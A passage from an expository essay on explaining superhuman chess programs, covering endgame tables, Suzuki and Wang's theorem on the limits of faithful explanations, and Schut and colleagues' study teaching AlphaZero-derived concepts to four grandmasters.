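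The race between a lone king and a pawn shows what such a program might contain. The pawn can stand on 48 squares and the king on any of the other 63, with either side to move, so a table that ignores the other king needs about 6,000 entries. Counting the moves needs no table but takes some calculation. The rule about stepping inside an imaginary square lets a player judge the race at a glance, without the table or the counting, with a small adjustment for pawns that can still advance two squares.

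Van Emden and Vellino describe two ways to write such a program for the queen and rook endgame. One uses rules that match whole groups of positions with moves. The other divides the endgame into stages, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and searches only for a way to complete the current stage. Both need far less memory than the table and far less calculation than a full search.

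They argue that programs of this kind are also the most economical. A little extra memory makes a full search much faster, and a little extra calculation makes a table much smaller, but each further addition helps less. The cheapest computer that could do the job would therefore run a program somewhere between a full search and a full table. They admit that for the queen and rook endgame this argument works only in an imaginary market, because even the cheapest real computers can store the table. A table for the whole game would need about 10^50 entries, so every strong program has to compromise between storage and calculation.

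But an efficient program can still be outside the human window. AlphaZero combines millions of stored parameters with a search of only a tiny part of the full tree of moves, and people can neither follow nor reproduce its judgement.

### A theorem about complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, try to prove that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. According to their theorem, an AI that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both understandable to people and completely faithful.

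They treat an AI system as a rule that gives every possible output y a probability Q(y | x) when the input is x. For a chess network, x is a position and y is a move. They then replace each of the four conditions with something measurable:

- The complexity of the environment is C(y | x), averaged over the cases the system will face. This is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output y from the input x, known as Kolmogorov complexity.
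- Performance is the average of −log Q(y | x), which is low when the system gives correct outputs a high probability.
- An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate all of the system's probabilities as precisely as anyone likes.
- The explanation must be short. A short explanation can still be baffling, but people cannot understand one that is too long to read.

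For any input x, any output y and any completely faithful explanation e of what the system does with x, they prove that

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the largest number of bits needed for a character, which is 7 for plain English text. The constant c is the same for all systems, inputs and outputs.

The idea of the proof is to turn the explanation into a program that produces y:

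1. Use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output.
2. Lay the outputs end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability.
3. Identify y by a binary number that falls inside its segment. A segment of length 1/8 takes about 3 bits, and in general the number takes −log Q(y | x) bits plus a few more.
4. Give the explanation and this number to a fixed program, which finds the segment and outputs y.

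The explanation and the number together can't be shorter than the shortest program for y, apart from the constant. The extra logarithm in the formula accounts for marking where the explanation ends.

Suppose the shortest program for an intricate picture takes 10 million bits, and −log Q for the picture is 1 million. A completely faithful explanation of the image generator's behaviour on this request then needs about 9 million bits. That is 1.3 million characters, longer than most novels, though a worse generator could have a shorter explanation.

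A complete explanation always exists, since the network's own parameters are one. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone reading English day and night takes in about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, reading the Leela network with 109 million parameters would take about five months, assuming 16 bits per parameter. The theorem also applies to a long explanation full of repetition, because a short program could generate the repetition.

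### How much does the theorem rule out in games?

The theorem barely restricts explanations of single moves. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so specifying one takes about 5 bits. A fixed program containing the rules can recover the move from the position and those bits, so C(y | x) is only about 5 bits plus a constant, however deep the idea behind the move. A list of the policy network's probabilities for the position would count as a completely faithful explanation. That list is short, but it gives no reasons for the move, just as an entry in an endgame table gives none.

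This happens because the definition concerns only behaviour. Suzuki and Wang note that researchers can include the internals by treating the activations as part of the output. An explanation would then have to reproduce thousands of internal numbers for each position. This is closer to what reverse engineering requires, but researchers still would not have to work out what any of the numbers mean.

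The theorem has another gap when applied to the whole game, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A program that stores the rules and searches every line to the end would play perfect chess, and van Emden and Vellino estimate its length at around 10,000 bytes. Its source code is a short and completely faithful explanation of a perfect player, but the program would never finish in practice. Perfect chess is therefore simple by the theorem's measure, even though nobody can play it. Suzuki and Wang recognise this limitation and suggest it as a subject for future work.

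Much the same is true of AlphaZero. It learned from the rules and its own games, so running its training code again with the same random numbers on perfectly repeatable hardware would reproduce every parameter. The code is much shorter than the parameters and would count as a completely faithful explanation, but it describes only how AlphaZero learned, which people already knew. A program that recreated a language model would also have to contain the human text the model was trained on.

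The theorem requires explanations to be short, but as Michie saw, people must also be able to carry out the calculation. Many explanations of superhuman programs fail because people can't do this, and the theorem doesn't cover that kind of failure.

It also applies only to completely faithful explanations, so it sets no limit on an explanation that gets 99% of moves right, or on one that describes a single mechanism, such as the channel that marks ladder breakers in Leela Zero. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for a given purpose, and that rules for governing AI should assume explanations will always be incomplete.

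### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero's search

Probing had already shown that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's activations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people don't have yet and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that another player, human or machine, can learn and use on a new task. It should contain nothing irrelevant.

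They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in training, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These positions probably depend on something AlphaZero learned late. In each one, they ran the tree search and compared the line AlphaZero preferred with a line it had rejected because of a poor value estimate or few visits. They left out pairs of lines AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary.

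They assumed that AlphaZero prefers one line to the other because of a concept, and that this concept corresponds to a direction in the activations of some layer. If z⁺(t) is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is the same for the rejected line, they looked for a list of weights v that satisfies

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t

and makes Σ|vᵢ| as small as possible. As in the earlier probes, this sets most of the weights to zero. For concepts that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. This is a convex optimisation problem, which means that a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on a merely good one. As printed, the conditions would also be satisfied by a list of zeros, so the working version presumably requires some minimum difference between the lines.

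A tiny invented layer with three activations shows why one comparison isn't enough:

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Score with v = (1, 0, 0) | Score with v = (0, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 3) | 2 against 1 | 0 against −3 |
| Second comparison | (3, 0, 2) | (1, 2, 1) | 3 against 1 | −2 against −1 |

Both candidates fit the first comparison, but only v = (1, 0, 0) fits the second. Schut and colleagues therefore also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off later. But the layer they relied on most has 16,384 activations, and many directions in a space that large can satisfy a modest number of comparisons. So a vector that fits may mean nothing outside the position it came from.

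To check the method, they applied it to concepts that people had already labelled. On new positions, the vectors satisfied the conditions 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes from a collection of test puzzles, and 76% for concepts from Stockfish. Adding a small amount of a strategic theme's vector to AlphaZero's activations could improve its choice of moves in puzzles on the same theme, especially when the vector had done well on new positions. These vectors therefore affect the policy network's output, but the experiment didn't test the new concepts.

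### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Most of the vectors were useless for teaching. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions, learning to match the final version's move probabilities, and was then tested on others. For comparison, a second student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

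In the examples Schut and colleagues show, students trained on positions that illustrate a concept improved much more on that concept than students trained on random positions. The concept-trained students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of ordinary self-play training. They also improved on random positions, so part of what they learned was general. Using this test as a filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

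The second filter concerned novelty. The researchers ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and broke each set of activations down into basic patterns. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k patterns of either kind:

novelty = error with k human-game patterns − error with k AlphaZero-game patterns

A concept passed only if this was positive for every k tested. This requirement removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original vectors.

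The filter is a weak test of whether an idea is new to people, since both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network and only the positions differ. Strong players may know an idea that rarely appears in their games because their opponents prevent it. The difference between the two sets was also small. In the main layer, the activations varied in about 5% more independent directions for AlphaZero's games (8,269) than for human games (7,857). Some of this difference may come from unusual arrangements of pieces rather than new knowledge.

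### Four grandmasters before and after

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. One was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the other three between 2700 and 2800. Each studied three or four concepts. In the first phase, they tried four puzzles for each concept without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the main lines from its search. In the last phase, they tried four new puzzles for each concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

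Schut and colleagues report the results as percentages without saying which grandmaster is which. The number of puzzles shows how many correct answers these represent:

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

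All four grandmasters scored higher, but together they gave only 11 more correct answers, and five of those came from the first grandmaster. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 39 percentage points. Without the first grandmaster, it runs from −6 to 36, so the other three grandmasters' gains could be due to chance.

One grandmaster seems to have learned a concept that involves improving the position of one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In the first puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn into attacking it, and then retreats to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. The difference matters in a line where White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because the provoked pawn has left Black's king more exposed. This grandmaster solved none of the concept's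 four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

The lesson failed to teach a concept about playing for space while behind in material. Before the lesson, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance in one puzzle, but not all the ideas behind it. In a later puzzle, the same grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because the opponent could reply with a rook move that keeps the extra material. AlphaZero allows this reply because it evaluates the rook as badly placed, and it continues to advance the pawn.

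### What else could explain the improvement?

The main weakness of the study is that it had no control group. The players solved different puzzles before and after the lesson, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets may have differed in difficulty. Giving half of the players the sets in the opposite order could have balanced this, but four players were too few to do it well.

The players may also have learned something more general than the concepts. After a dozen puzzles where the natural move was wrong, a grandmaster has good reason to look for an unusual one. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the concepts could have tested this, and the researchers made that comparison for the student networks. At least one participant, Kramnik, was already familiar with AlphaZero because he had co-authored the earlier study of its human concepts.

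A convincing study would need many more players. Suppose that general practice alone would have raised the score from 25% to 35%. To have an 80% chance of telling this apart from 46%, each group would need about 300 answers, or 26 players with 12 puzzles each, by the standard sample-size formula. Few people play at this level, so a larger study would probably have to use weaker players and easier concepts.

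The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the last phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but then chose another. They had only four examples of each concept and limited time.

The choice of concepts makes the results harder to generalise. Different players saw different concepts, so we can't tell a good learner from an easy concept. The researchers also selected the puzzles for quality and described the concepts in words afterwards. One description, "improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's", fits a large share of good chess moves. The researchers could have tested whether a concept's puzzles belong together by asking players who had not seen the lessons to sort the puzzles into groups.

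### What does a successful lesson prove?

Even a large improvement by the grandmasters in a well-controlled study would not show that AlphaZero uses the concept. The grandmasters studied moves from AlphaZero's search, and the concept vectors only determined which positions they studied. Positions chosen another way, such as those where the two versions of AlphaZero disagreed most, might have taught them just as much.

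Lessons can help even when they describe nothing inside the program. Someone who learns the rule about the square will play the race between king and pawn as well as an endgame table, but the table contains no such rule. The descriptions that o3 wrote from theme keywords alone also helped the weaker player in Cui and colleagues' experiment.

An accurate explanation of how a program works may be impossible to teach, or useless to a player. For example, knowing which attention head in Leela links a later rook move to a knight sacrifice will not help anyone find the sacrifice. Whether a lesson succeeds or fails is therefore not evidence of whether the program has the concept being taught.

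To test whether AlphaZero uses the concept the grandmasters learned, researchers could subtract the concept vector from its activations in the puzzles they solved. If AlphaZero uses the concept, it should become less likely to choose the moves they learned, while its other moves should change much less. Subtracting random vectors of the same size would provide a control. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the chess study, treats checking that a concept influences the model and translating it for people as separate stages, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

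### Teaching as a goal in itself

People who want to play better chess may not care whether a lesson matches AlphaZero's computation, as long as it helps. Schut and colleagues see such lessons as a reason to study programs that surpass people. They think most research on explanation tries to fit what a program knows into concepts people already have, whereas lessons could extend human knowledge. They give the example of a system that diagnoses cancer more accurately than doctors. If doctors could learn the reasons behind its diagnoses, they might apply them to cases the system was never built for.

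Michie's reason was supervision. Van Emden and Vellino retell one of his examples, in which the Dutch steel company Hoogovens automated a rolling mill in the 1970s and kept human operators to step in if something went wrong. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing. At first, they were tempted to interfere when it was working properly, and after they learned to leave it alone, they failed to interfere when they should have. For supervision, a lesson does have to be faithful to the program, because operators who had learned an excellent but different way of running the mill would still misjudge the computer's actions.

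Interaction might make lessons more effective. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it rejected them. Grandmasters are most likely to wonder what was wrong with the natural move, and this would show them. But Berliner and Day could try any move they liked against Thompson's table, and the replies did not teach them to win. A player who receives only moves still has to work out the idea behind them.

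Some of AlphaZero's knowledge may also be bad advice for people. AlphaZero chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, and its training doesn't reward winning quickly. People get tired, run short of time and play against opponents who make mistakes. Schut and colleagues observed that the grandmasters sometimes preferred a safer move, or one that would be harder for a human opponent. A plan that requires ten precise moves in a row may be AlphaZero's best choice but still be a poor one for a grandmaster who understands it completely.
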